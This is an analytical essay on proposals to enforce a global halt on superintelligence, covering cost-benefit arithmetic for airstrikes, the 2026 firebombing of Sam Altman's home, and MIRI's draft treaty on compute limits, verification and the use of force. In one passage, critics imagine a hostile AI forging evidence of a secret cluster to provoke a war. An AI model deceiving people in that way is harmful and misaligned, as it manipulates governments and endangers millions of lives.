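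Suppose, purely for illustration, that extinction would kill eight billion people and a nuclear war two billion. If attacking a nuclear-armed country carries a 10% chance of such a war, the expected toll is 200 million deaths. Suppose also that the facility has a 5% chance of leading to extinction, and that an attack would end the project and reduce that chance to 1%. The attack would then avert 320 million expected deaths, more than the 200 million it would be expected to cause, and so would be worth its risk.

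Now suppose that the government rebuilds underground within two years. There might be a one-in-five chance that a settlement or an alignment breakthrough removes the danger before the project resumes. The extinction risk would then fall only from 5% to 4%. The attack would avert 80 million expected deaths but cause 200 million, so the verdict would reverse.

| Case | Extinction risk without and with a strike | Expected deaths averted | Expected deaths from war | Better choice |
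|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike ends the project | 5% → 1% | 320 million | 200 million | Strike |
| Strike only delays it | 5% → 4% | 80 million | 200 million | No strike |
| Strike only delays it, but the danger is ten times greater | 50% → 40% | 800 million | 200 million | Strike |
| Strike only delays it, and the target has no nuclear weapons (1% chance of war) | 5% → 4% | 80 million | 20 million | Strike |

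The third case helps to explain why Yudkowsky and his critics fail to address each other's arguments. Someone who thinks catastrophe very likely will consider even a short delay worth a serious risk of war. But if the danger is put at 5%, an attack is worthwhile only if it is decisive or the target cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons.

However, *a* should measure the danger from the particular data centre, which may be lower than Yudkowsky's estimate of the general danger. He may be almost certain that an ASI built with present methods would kill everyone, but that data centre might never produce one. If he gave the North Korean project a 10% chance of reaching ASI before someone stopped it by other means, *a* could not exceed 10%. A strike that gained the same two years would then remove about two percentage points of risk, less than the 2.5 it needs to remove with these numbers. So even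 a reader who accepts the whole extinction argument would need to know a good deal about the target to judge the strike.

Counting future people makes strikes easier to justify, because survivors of a nuclear war could have descendants, while extinction would rule out all future generations. If *E* includes everyone who might otherwise have been born, it could be thousands of times larger than *W*, and nearly any strike that reduced the extinction risk would pass the test. Yudkowsky ranks preventing extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, which fits this way of counting. But counting this way also calls for caution, because a rule that approves almost every attack gives governments little help in deciding which ones to avoid.

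He would probably add that tolerating one violation invites more. In the North Korean example he speaks of letting a country "shatter a setup that protects all life on Earth". Further violations can matter more than the danger from the single building. In the second case above, the strike causes 120 million more expected deaths than it averts. But if backing down encouraged other governments to leave the agreement, and their projects together raised the extinction risk by more than 1.5 percentage points, the strike would be the better choice. Bombing a country could also drive members out of the agreement, however, and that would count against the strike.

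Yudkowsky hopes the threat never has to be carried out. Suppose it deters nine out of ten governments that would otherwise build a forbidden data centre, each as dangerous as the one in the example. Deterring each of the nine prevents 400 million expected deaths, while striking the tenth, which ignores the threat, adds a net 120 million. The policy prevents an average of 348 million expected deaths per government, so it looks excellent even though each strike is a mistake. But the tenth government can do the same calculation and conclude that the states making the threat won't carry it out. If enough governments reason this way, the threat no longer deters nine out of ten.

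### Nuclear brinkmanship

Some of the sharpest criticism of the TIME article came from people who also fear AI. They asked readers to imagine the threat reversed, with Xi Jinping announcing that AI is an imminent danger to humanity and giving the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI before China attacks data centres in Silicon Valley.

The United States would almost certainly refuse. It would suspect a bluff and worry that giving in would invite further ultimatums from China and others. It might instead speed up its AI research to find a defence, cut corners on safety, and move its data centres to places that are harder to hit. When the six months ran out, China would either back down, having made the race worse without gaining anything, or start a war between two nuclear powers.

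Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he was describing how to enforce a treaty. The United States and China would first agree to stop, and would then warn a smaller country that had not. A small country facing both of them might well give in, particularly if they offered it a share of the benefits of safe AI. This defence works for North Korea but not if Russia or China stays out of the treaty, and the TIME article made no exception for such countries.

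Critics also point out that governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have many other options. They could impose sanctions on the holdout country, cut off its supply of chips, restrict its access to the internet, and spend trillions on alignment research. Yudkowsky doesn't reject these measures, and he now presents the airstrike as a last resort after diplomacy has failed. But they affect the comparison of risks, because the relevant value of *a* is the extinction risk from one holdout in a world that already controls most chips and spends heavily on safety. That risk is surely lower than the risk in 2023, and it falls further as the coalition that could carry out a strike gets stronger.

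One famous success came in 1962, when President Kennedy demanded that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba, and it did. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The two countries also came close to war by accident during the crisis, which is a reason to avoid another such confrontation.

An agreement that lasts as long as Yudkowsky thinks necessary might require several such confrontations. If enforcement carried a 0.5% risk of nuclear war each year, the risk over 30 years would be

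1 − 0.995³⁰ ≈ 14%

That is more than the 10% assumed above for a single strike. A government that accepts a small risk in one crisis should therefore ask how many more crises the policy will lead to.

### Countries that never signed

Many critics think it is immoral to attack countries that have not joined the agreement, regardless of the risk of war. Suppose Uganda builds a data centre to seek a cure for a disease that afflicts its people. Governments with which it has no agreement order it to stop, and bomb the building when it refuses. Uganda has broken no promise, and its project may be harmless.

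In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky argues that who should make the rules for a product depends on how far its harm extends. If a product endangers only customers who know the risk, he would leave the matter to them and the company. If it may harm people nearby, as cigarette smoke does, cities and countries can make their own rules, and people can choose where to live. ASI could kill people on the other side of the planet, who cannot escape it by moving, so he thinks the rules must be international.

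This is a good reason for other countries to take an interest in what Uganda builds, but it does not settle who decides whether the Ugandan system is dangerous. The falling cap makes that question harder to settle. If algorithms keep improving at their recent pace, a cluster that breaks the rule in a decade or so might resemble one a university owns today. Airstrikes on hospitals and universities would be an absurd way to enforce such a limit, and the threat of them would deter nobody.

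Some defenders compare AI with biological weapons. They argue that a country that openly built such weapons would have to expect other states to respond, possibly by force, even if it had never joined the Biological Weapons Convention. That prediction may be right, but the convention itself directs complaints to the UN Security Council and does not authorise states to use force. "Preventive strikes: the law and the nuclear record" covers the legal question and Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor in Iraq, which defenders cite as a strike that did not lead to a wider war.

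Yudkowsky also rejects the charge that a ban would require worldwide tyranny. In the 1940s and 1950s, he writes, some people thought only a world dictatorship could keep every country from acquiring nuclear weapons. Governments then slowed the weapons' spread for decades without making ordinary people report to inspectors. For nearly everyone, he argues, a ban on building superintelligence would add very little to the list of things they must not do.

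The nuclear precedent is encouraging, but a similar agreement on AI would be harder to reach for two reasons. Governments agreed on nuclear controls after seeing the danger at Hiroshima and in the Cuban missile crisis. Also, nobody could earn billions by selling nuclear weapons to the public, whereas AI companies have more than a billion customers. Several countries outside the original five still built nuclear weapons. If one ASI is enough to kill everybody, controls on AI would have to be more effective than that.

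### Hidden sites and mistaken estimates

A government that expects an airstrike will try to hide the target, and smaller clusters are hard to find (see "What is being proposed and the terms it uses"). Tracking every GPU, as Yudkowsky demands, would help because a country that cannot buy chips cannot build a hidden cluster, but it works less well for chips already sold. Hiding a project also costs money and slows the work, so the threat of an airstrike may still reduce the danger somewhat even if it drives projects into hiding. However, outsiders would then not know how far those projects had got.

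Poor information can also lead governments to attack a site that does not exist. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq partly over weapons of mass destruction that it turned out not to have. Critics of the airstrike proposal also worry that an AI that wanted to harm humanity could trick the enforcers into starting a war by forging evidence of a secret cluster in a nuclear-armed country. Ignoring every clue would be dangerous too, but these cases suggest that inspectors should confirm the evidence before anyone launches a strike, if the accused country lets them in.

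The estimate of extinction risk is even more fragile. In the example of a strike that ends the project, the break-even value of *a* is about 3.1%. A leader who believes the risk is 5% would order the attack, but if the correct figure were 3%, it would kill more people than it saved. Published estimates range from below 1% to above 99%, and there is no accepted method for deciding between them.

People with unusually high estimates should therefore be reluctant to act on them alone. If ten governments can launch a strike, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmless data centre to be dangerous, there is a 40% chance that at least one will attack it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If two governments had to agree, and their errors were also independent, a given pair would have a 0.25% chance of making the mistake together. Real governments share intelligence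 and can share its errors, so the improvement would be smaller, but it is still a strong reason to require joint decisions.

The objection has less force against Yudkowsky personally, because he is asking governments to adopt a policy, and they can consult other experts first. He also warns against the opposite mistake of rejecting the extinction argument because one dislikes what it might justify. How dangerous ASI is doesn't depend on whether believing in the danger could lead somebody to violence, as it did in April 2026.

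### The attacks of April 2026

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, a man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses in San Francisco owned by Sam Altman of OpenAI. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. The FBI agent Villalobos (2026) writes in *Criminal Complaint* that the same man reached OpenAI's headquarters at about 5 a.m. and struck the glass doors with a chair. According to security staff, he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

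The accused is Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Police found him carrying more incendiary devices and a three-part document. According to the complaint, he wrote in it that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, discussed "our impending extinction", and listed the names and addresses of people who run or invest in AI companies. He also wrote that if he was going to urge others to commit crimes, he "must lead by example".

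Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home will remain* reports that the suspect faces eight state charges, including two of attempted murder, and pleaded not guilty on 5 May. Prosecutors say that he planned the attack for weeks and brought a gun from Texas. Later that month Judge Kenneth Wine refused to release him before trial. Wine accepted that he might be seriously ill but considered him a danger to the public. Federal prosecutors have also charged him with possessing an unregistered weapon and with attempted destruction of property by explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison.

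His lawyers say he was psychotic. Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes his public defender, Diamond Ward, who called the case "a property crime at best". According to the Associated Press (2026), she told reporters after his plea that he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against the danger of AI. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who they suspected might have helped him. She had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout.

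As of July the case had not come to trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reports that the defendant has a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion, which in California can mean treatment instead of prosecution, but that his lawyers were not pursuing it for now. On 8 July a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

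A few days after the first attack, a passenger in a car appeared to fire a gun towards Altman's home. At about the same time, somebody in Indianapolis fired 13 rounds at the house of a city councilman who had supported a data-centre developer's application, and left a note reading "no data centers". The shooter seems to have objected to the data centre itself, and people oppose data centres for many reasons unrelated to extinction. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* found "no clear trend" of AI-related violence.

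### Whether talk of extinction radicalises people

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, holds people like Yudkowsky partly responsible. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes her argument that if prominent figures keep insisting that extinction is imminent, nobody should be surprised when someone takes extreme action. She argues that young, anxious people looking for a purpose can become radical without anyone calling for violence, and she does not accuse these figures of calling for it. Altman responded to the attack by asking everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

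Weiss-Blatt also points to an earlier warning in November 2025, when OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place. Callers had told police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. He had disappeared after an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence and allegedly assaulted one of the group's leaders. Stop AI says it removed him that year and remains committed to nonviolence.

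PauseAI, which organises protests for a halt to the most advanced AI, says Moreno-Gama joined its public online forum about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In one message, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He also joined the forum of another campaign group, Stop AI, and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group told him it would, and he stopped posting there.

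PauseAI forbids violence and condemned the attack. Holly Elmore, who runs its separate American organisation, told Goldman that she had expelled the founders of Stop AI from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law, though only through civil disobedience. She says her group vets its volunteers and that Moreno-Gama never held a role in it. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against confusing people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. He thinks ignoring the first group may drive some of them to extremes, as he says happened with the Luddites, the English textile workers who eventually smashed machines.

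The document partly supports Weiss-Blatt's charge. Its author evidently believed that AI might cause extinction, and he had spent time among people who say so. But his case alone cannot show how much the warnings contributed, because he may have been psychotic, and people with psychosis fixate on many different ideas. At least one of the groups also told him that it would not tolerate talk of violence, which counts in their favour.

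Yudkowsky accepts that leaders of a movement must ask their followers to behave peacefully, and says that they do. He does not think anyone can expect them to succeed every time, given how common mental illness is. He argues that nobody could discuss any serious danger if one disturbed person's possible reaction were enough to silence a warning. He also accuses some advocates of faster AI development of taunting his side for not being violent, in the hope that an attack would discredit it.

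This is a sound defence of saying that AI might kill everyone, but a weaker defence of careless wording. A speaker can give a high estimate of the danger and add, each time, that attacking people would be wrong and useless. Adding this takes little effort, and it may matter to the listeners Weiss-Blatt has in mind.

### Lawful and private force

Critics ask how Yudkowsky can favour airstrikes but condemn firebombs. He answers in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* by distinguishing lawful, predictable force from attacks by individuals. A state ultimately collects taxes by force, he argues, but anyone can learn the rules, pay, and never meet that force. In a well-run country, such violence comes from a few known sources, so people can predict and avoid it. They cannot do that if any stranger may decide to attack them. He wants Altman to face the same ban on building superintelligence as everyone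 else, and to fear no other violence.

He adds that private violence would fail. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to close it, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, the others would buy the chips it no longer needed. A researcher who dropped out would delay a discovery by perhaps a few months. Closing one coal-fired power station reduces warming a little, but Yudkowsky thinks stopping 5% of AI research would only delay the same disaster slightly. He compares such violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which would be useless however desperate the parent was.

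Violence may also set the cause back. Yudkowsky claims that nonviolent movements succeed more often, especially in countries with a working police force. One reader of his essay, who had reviewed the research on protest, was 80% confident that violent protest doesn't work and 90% confident that peaceful protest does, but only 40% confident that violence plausibly backfires. On these estimates, the case that violence fails is stronger than the case that it backfires. Another reader doubted the evidence, because violent movements that win often persuade historians to call them something else.

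The argument that private attacks would be useless also limits what states may do. Bombing one data centre while every other country keeps building would accomplish no more than a private attack, because companies would buy chips and carry on elsewhere. Yudkowsky's case for airstrikes depends on an effective worldwide ban already being in place. No such ban exists, so by his reasoning a government that bombed a data centre today to prevent ASI would risk a war without achieving its aim.

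Some of Yudkowsky's readers were uneasy that he relied so heavily on the argument that violence would not work. It might suggest that firebombing would be acceptable if it did work, and an attacker may believe that his own attack will. Yudkowsky has denied thinking that success would make it acceptable, and says he chose the argument because it should persuade even people who doubt that his side has any morals. Still, a simple rule against murder is safer than a calculation of consequences, particularly for someone who is ill or desperate and likely to get the calculation wrong.

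One reader objected to Yudkowsky's trust in states, accepting that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but denying that states always punish predictably. The reader argued that Parliament was right to take up arms against King Charles I, the lawful ruler, in the English Civil War because it was defending rules he had broken. Modern governments also make exceptions to their own laws, and their violence can then be as arbitrary as a criminal's.

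The example shows that a government can lose its claim to use force, but it does not justify an attack by a man with a Molotov cocktail. Parliament was an established body that could debate, negotiate, command an army and answer to at least some of the people it claimed to represent. A lone attacker gives his victims no rule they could follow to be safe. Americans who want to stop OpenAI can vote, sue, protest and lobby Congress, where members have already introduced bills to stop it.

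The objection is much more damaging to airstrikes abroad. Yudkowsky concedes that predictable force can still be unjust, as when a peasant must hand over two-thirds of his harvest. Similarly, a country outside the agreement could avoid the bombs by obeying, but it would have had no say in the rule. The governments that wrote the rule would also judge whether the country had broken it and then send the aircraft. Such force would be closer to law if the accused government could attend an inspection and contest the ruling, but the TIME article provided for neither.

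## A draft treaty that authorises force

In November 2025, MIRI published a fifteen-article draft agreement by Scher and colleagues that would halt progress towards ASI while letting people keep using existing AI. Article XII sets out when members may use force, including against countries that never joined. Unlike Yudkowsky's TIME article, the draft names a body to hear accusations and gives an accused member a chance to reply. Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign soon, and they describe their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

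### A council of two

The United States and China would be the only members of the Executive Council at first. They could add others, and all members would have to agree to every new decision. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work of tracking chips, supervising training runs and deciding which research to restrict. Either the United States or China could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

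The two governments would also check on each other. The technical body would have to give them all its information unfiltered, and their own intelligence agencies would do much of the verification, because the authors expect each country to insist on analysing the other itself. China claims Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC is based, as its territory, so the authors suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without becoming a party, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

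Other countries would gain by joining, because members could own AI chips and run existing models under supervision, and would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) offers a similar bargain, giving countries that agree not to have nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology.

### What sixteen chips can do

Under the draft treaty, anyone could train a model with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code, show its data and get written approval from a US inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.

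The draft treaty bans post-training, or further training of an existing model, starting at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. The lower limit for post-training is meant to keep people from improving those released models much.

The agreement would also require any group of chips with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. MIRI notes, however, that a well-funded university laboratory might own about that many.

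The limit on chips and the limits on training fit together. If a training run achieves half of an H100's peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, sixteen H100s manage

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

At that rate they reach 10²² FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, and 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years. The owner of an undeclared cluster could easily carry out a run that needs approval, but would need about four years to complete a banned one. Scher and colleagues arrive at half these times because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs twice as fast as the more usual 16-bit arithmetic. The agreement counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a cheater who used 8-bit arithmetic would reach the banned level in about two years.

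Larger clusters get there much sooner, and an appendix to the agreement gives the authorities correspondingly less time to register them.

| Undeclared H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 6 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 23 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 2 days | 8 months | Day 100 |
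| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | Year 2 |

These targets don't quite match the agreement itself. Article V gives each country 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but the appendix allows up to two years for clusters with between 16 and 100 chips.

The ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is deliberately low. It matches the limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for MAGIC, and a training run of that size cost around a million dollars in 2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues that the limit should be cautious because nobody knows how much computation an ASI would take. MIRI admits that even this limit is risky, because 10²⁴ FLOP might already be enough to build an ASI by the time governments sign.

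### Why the authors want to restrict research

A limit on computation won't hold AI back for long if better algorithms keep cutting the computation needed for a given ability threefold each year. A model that takes *C* FLOP to train today would then take

*C* ÷ 3ᵗ

after *t* years. After three years the divisor is 27, and the sixteen chips that now need four years for a banned run could produce an equally capable model in under two months. After a little over four years the divisor reaches 100. A model that requires 10²⁴ FLOP today would then need only the 10²² that anybody may use without supervision. In a little over six years, a developer could match GPT-6 Astra without breaking the ban.

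Governments could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would be policing home computers. The authors doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. Governments would have some warning of a steady trend, but a single invention could make the limits obsolete before anyone adjusted them. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold on its own, according to an estimate the authors cite.

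They conclude that governments have to slow algorithmic progress too, although they concede restricting research is normally a bad idea. Article VIII covers research that would bring general AI materially closer to ASI or make the agreement harder to verify. This includes work on more efficient training methods, better AI chips and better ways of making them. The technical body would permit some of this work under supervision and prohibit the rest, and members could not fund, teach or publish what it prohibited. Researchers could still work on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery.

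The article also restricts research on distributed training, in which chips at many sites work on one model. If someone hid 100,000 H100s in 6,250 groups of 16, each group would need four years to finish a banned training run. Working together, the groups could finish one in about six hours if the connections between them were fast enough. Better distributed training methods would let them do this over slower connections.

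American courts might not allow such restrictions. Since 1946 the Atomic Energy Act has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anybody produces it, but nobody knows whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

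### Finding the chips and watching them

Authorities would use sales records, satellite images and data on electricity use to look for chips. They would require owners to report their clusters, and would pay some owners to move their chips to monitored sites. They would also offer asylum to foreign whistleblowers. Inspectors might visit every aluminium smelter, because a smelter uses about as much power as a large data centre and its owner could have converted it into one.

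Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. MIRI concedes that a 16-chip cluster "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given before the paper came out, Scher (2025) worried that the United States and China might each set aside some chips before inspectors arrived and recruit a few top scientists to use them.

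The draft treaty would combine many imperfect methods of detecting secret projects. Such a project needs chips, power, builders and researchers, and any of these could give it away. This argument is persuasive for a project with tens of thousands of chips but much less so for one with a few hundred. Critics point to the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and broke the Biological Weapons Convention for well over a decade, mostly without Western intelligence noticing. Unlike the draft treaty, however, that convention had no system of inspections.

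Inspectors would also have to work out what the declared chips were doing. A finished model, unlike one in training, can run on separate groups of chips that hardly communicate. If inspectors restricted the connections between small groups of chips, the owner could still run chatbots, but training a large model would be impractically slow. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of an operator's declared work and compare the results. Chips that securely reported their own workloads would make this easier, but the authors expect them to take another two to five years to develop.

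Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that every additional measure to verify compliance may reveal something valuable to a rival, so governments have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to police a complete ban on nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that required intrusive inspections.

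Scher and colleagues cite the same treaty as a precedent for starting with what governments can verify. The precedent is discouraging for the rest of their plan, because governments that followed it would leave out small clusters and research. Scher and colleagues themselves argue that a cap on large training runs will not last without controls on both.

### Article XII, clause by clause

The article opens with the claim that the development of ASI anywhere threatens every member. It invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions" ("Preventive strikes: the law and the nuclear record" discusses whether the law permits such actions).

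Paragraph 2 allows a member to take what the agreement calls Protective Actions without the council's permission. The member must have "credible evidence" that a state or anyone else is working towards ASI, or is about to, in breach of the agreement's limits. The agreement does not define credible evidence, but its definitions count any unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limits as an attempt to build ASI. The member therefore does not have to show that anybody intends to build ASI or is close to building it. Evidence of an unapproved training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would have cost about two million dollars in 2025, would be enough.

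The action must also be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Governments could easily use that exception routinely. An accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, but 10,000 H100s would exceed the treaty's computation limit in about two days, so a government that wanted to strike could say it had no time for sanctions. It would usually be wrong, because those chips would need about six more years to match the computation used for GPT-6 Astra. There would be plenty of time for diplomacy unless the developer had secretly made a large advance in algorithms. The drafters could fix this by making the exception depend on how close a project is to dangerous capabilities.

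Paragraph 3 permits measures including sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chip clusters and military action to disable or destroy AI hardware. Under paragraph 4, members must limit harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which gives the attacker considerable discretion. The authors decided against requiring data centres to stay away from cities, partly because they think governments could shut one down without much collateral damage, which is more plausible for a cyberattack than for an airstrike.

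Paragraph 5 forbids members to use a Protective Action as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a regime or pursuing wider military aims. It rules out permanent occupation but does not mention temporary occupation. Under paragraph 6, the attacker must publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security permits, giving the action's purpose, the activities and assets under attack, and the conditions for ending it.

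The attacker would have to stop if the coalition certified that the forbidden work had ceased, if someone verified that the chips had been surrendered or destroyed, or if the attacker itself decided that the threat had passed. But Council members can veto the technical body's decisions, so if the United States or China were the attacker, it could apparently block the certification.

In paragraph 8, members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. The promise binds a member that comes under attack, but not a country outside the agreement. The council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds an action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can call for sanctions on the attacker, demand that the attacker give up AI hardware, or recommend Protective Actions against it.

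### The version on the book's website

The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book has an earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its drafters say they are not well versed in international law. Its *Article XII* is almost word for word the same, and the only substantive change is that the council must report its review to a conference of all the members. The rest of the agreement differs much more.

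| | Book's website | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries | The United States and China, and any others they admit |
| Most council decisions | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Verification | A new international agency | Mainly US and Chinese efforts, which a technical body coordinates |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Silence for 30 days counts as approval, though the agency may extend the period | Written approval from a US and a Chinese inspector |
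| Restricted research | Any improvement in the methods behind frontier models, and all AI research outside machine learning | Work that would bring ASI materially closer or undermine verification |
| Former AI researchers | Monitoring of their jobs and whereabouts | Monitoring of their jobs |

The paper's narrower research ban and lighter surveillance are improvements, but its council is a weaker check on force. Like the Baruch Plan, the website text gives no country a veto over penalties. If the United States bombed a data centre without good reason, a majority of the 15 members could condemn it under the website text, but the United States could block that finding under the paper's rules. The change makes the agreement more attractive to Washington and Beijing, whose participation the authors consider indispensable, at the expense of all other countries. In both versions, a single country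 can judge the evidence for itself and attack before any review begins.

### When the suspect is a council member or a nuclear power

Suppose American intelligence finds signs of a secret cluster at a Chinese military base. The United States could lodge a complaint and then request a challenge inspection, for which China would have to open the site within 24 hours. Under the paper's rules, an inspection needs consensus on the council, so China could block it. Under the website's rules, the council could order it with eight of 15 votes if every member voted.

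A Chinese refusal would look suspicious, but China could also stop the council from finding a violation, calling for sanctions or recommending force. The United States would then have to do nothing, apply its own pressure or act alone under Article XII. The agreement's peaceful procedures are therefore least effective in a dispute between the United States and China, which is the dispute most likely to end in nuclear war.

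Article XII makes no exception for nuclear powers. Members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met the conditions, but a government under attack would surely say that the conditions had not been met. The authors acknowledge that no agreement can prevent a country from doing what it thinks its security requires. They put the threat in writing because they believe that deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences in advance. If Katzke and Futerman are right that rational states would need little enforcement, the threat may seldom matter between the United States and China.

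Critics doubt that any government would use the force the treaty authorises against a nuclear power. In 1994 Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in exchange for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia took Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, and neither the United States nor Britain sent troops to fight. Defenders of the draft treaty answer that Ukraine received a great deal of military aid, and that governments would do more if they believed everyone's survival was at stake. They might, but they would still fear nuclear retaliation, and the government they were threatening would know that.

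### Whether existing models help to build ASI

The agreement lets people keep running existing models, which is safe only if those models can't do much to advance AI by themselves. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing AIs "don't obviously seem capable enough" to do so. Evidence from the autumn of 2026 suggests that they are becoming capable enough. If they are, governments would have to police inference as well as training.

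Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, set Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. They found that the model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

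This matters for the agreement because a secret project would be short of computing power for experiments. On tasks like these, 16 hidden H100s could do as much with the model choosing the experiments as about 37 could with the best human expert choosing them. Anthropic has not released the weights of Opus 5.5, but the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the leading ones on general benchmarks. If the gap is similar in research, a downloadable model may already be about as good as the best expert at choosing experiments. However, eight tasks are a small sample, and choosing experiments is only part of research.

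METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) uses OpenAI's published data on its own base models to calculate how quickly their pretraining loss has fallen. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's code. It has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. Larger training runs and better data can also reduce loss, so this doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times faster. But it does make the figure of threefold improvement a year look out of date, as MIRI had already suspected. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the 27-fold saving would take 17 months instead of three years.

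The 2025 assumption is no longer safe, so a government that signed now would need to stop existing models from doing forbidden research, for example by monitoring what users ask of them or restricting who may run the best ones. Article VII goes further and requires owners to switch off their chips if inspectors cannot tell whether the chips are doing prohibited work. Applied widely, that rule would take away the AI services that give countries a reason to join. Scher anticipated this problem and cited it as a reason to act quickly. The new evidence strengthens his argument, but it also means that the agreement as written would no longer be enough.

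### Surveillance

Many people object that the agreement would help governments to oppress their citizens. To check the research ban, US and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors inside companies. The paper argues that this is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main hardware companies employ about a million. The paper also suggests that governments might want to treat a deliberate attempt to build ASI as a crime against humanity.

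They reply that the present course is worse, because if a company built an ASI that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear research, and that narrow powers, transparency and shared international control would make abuse less likely.

That comparison is reasonable for someone who expects ASI soon, but anyone who doesn't will compare the agreement with ordinary life and find it intrusive. The reply has also weakened since 2025, because it assumes that human specialists do the research. Scher acknowledged this assumption when he argued that inspectors would have few people to track. If existing models can do much of the work, inspectors might have to monitor the requests of more than a billion users.

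### How the halt would end

The agreement has no expiry date. A member may leave after 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. During those 12 months it must hand over or disable its covered chips and its equipment for making advanced ones, and it remains subject to Article XII after it leaves. To leave properly, the United States would have to give up most of the world's AI computing power. A government determined to build ASI would more likely keep its chips and expel the inspectors, so the exit terms depend on the threat of force.

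The agreement also does not state when the halt should end. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions, including a field of alignment research with years of success behind it, a consensus that its methods would work on ASI, and strong controls on misuse. Critics who favour slower, supervised development say the agreement lacks an exit plan. They want to study the most capable models that people can safely control and use them to speed up alignment research, and they fear the ban would stifle that research. Some have also tested similar agreements in war games and report that the agreements often break down.

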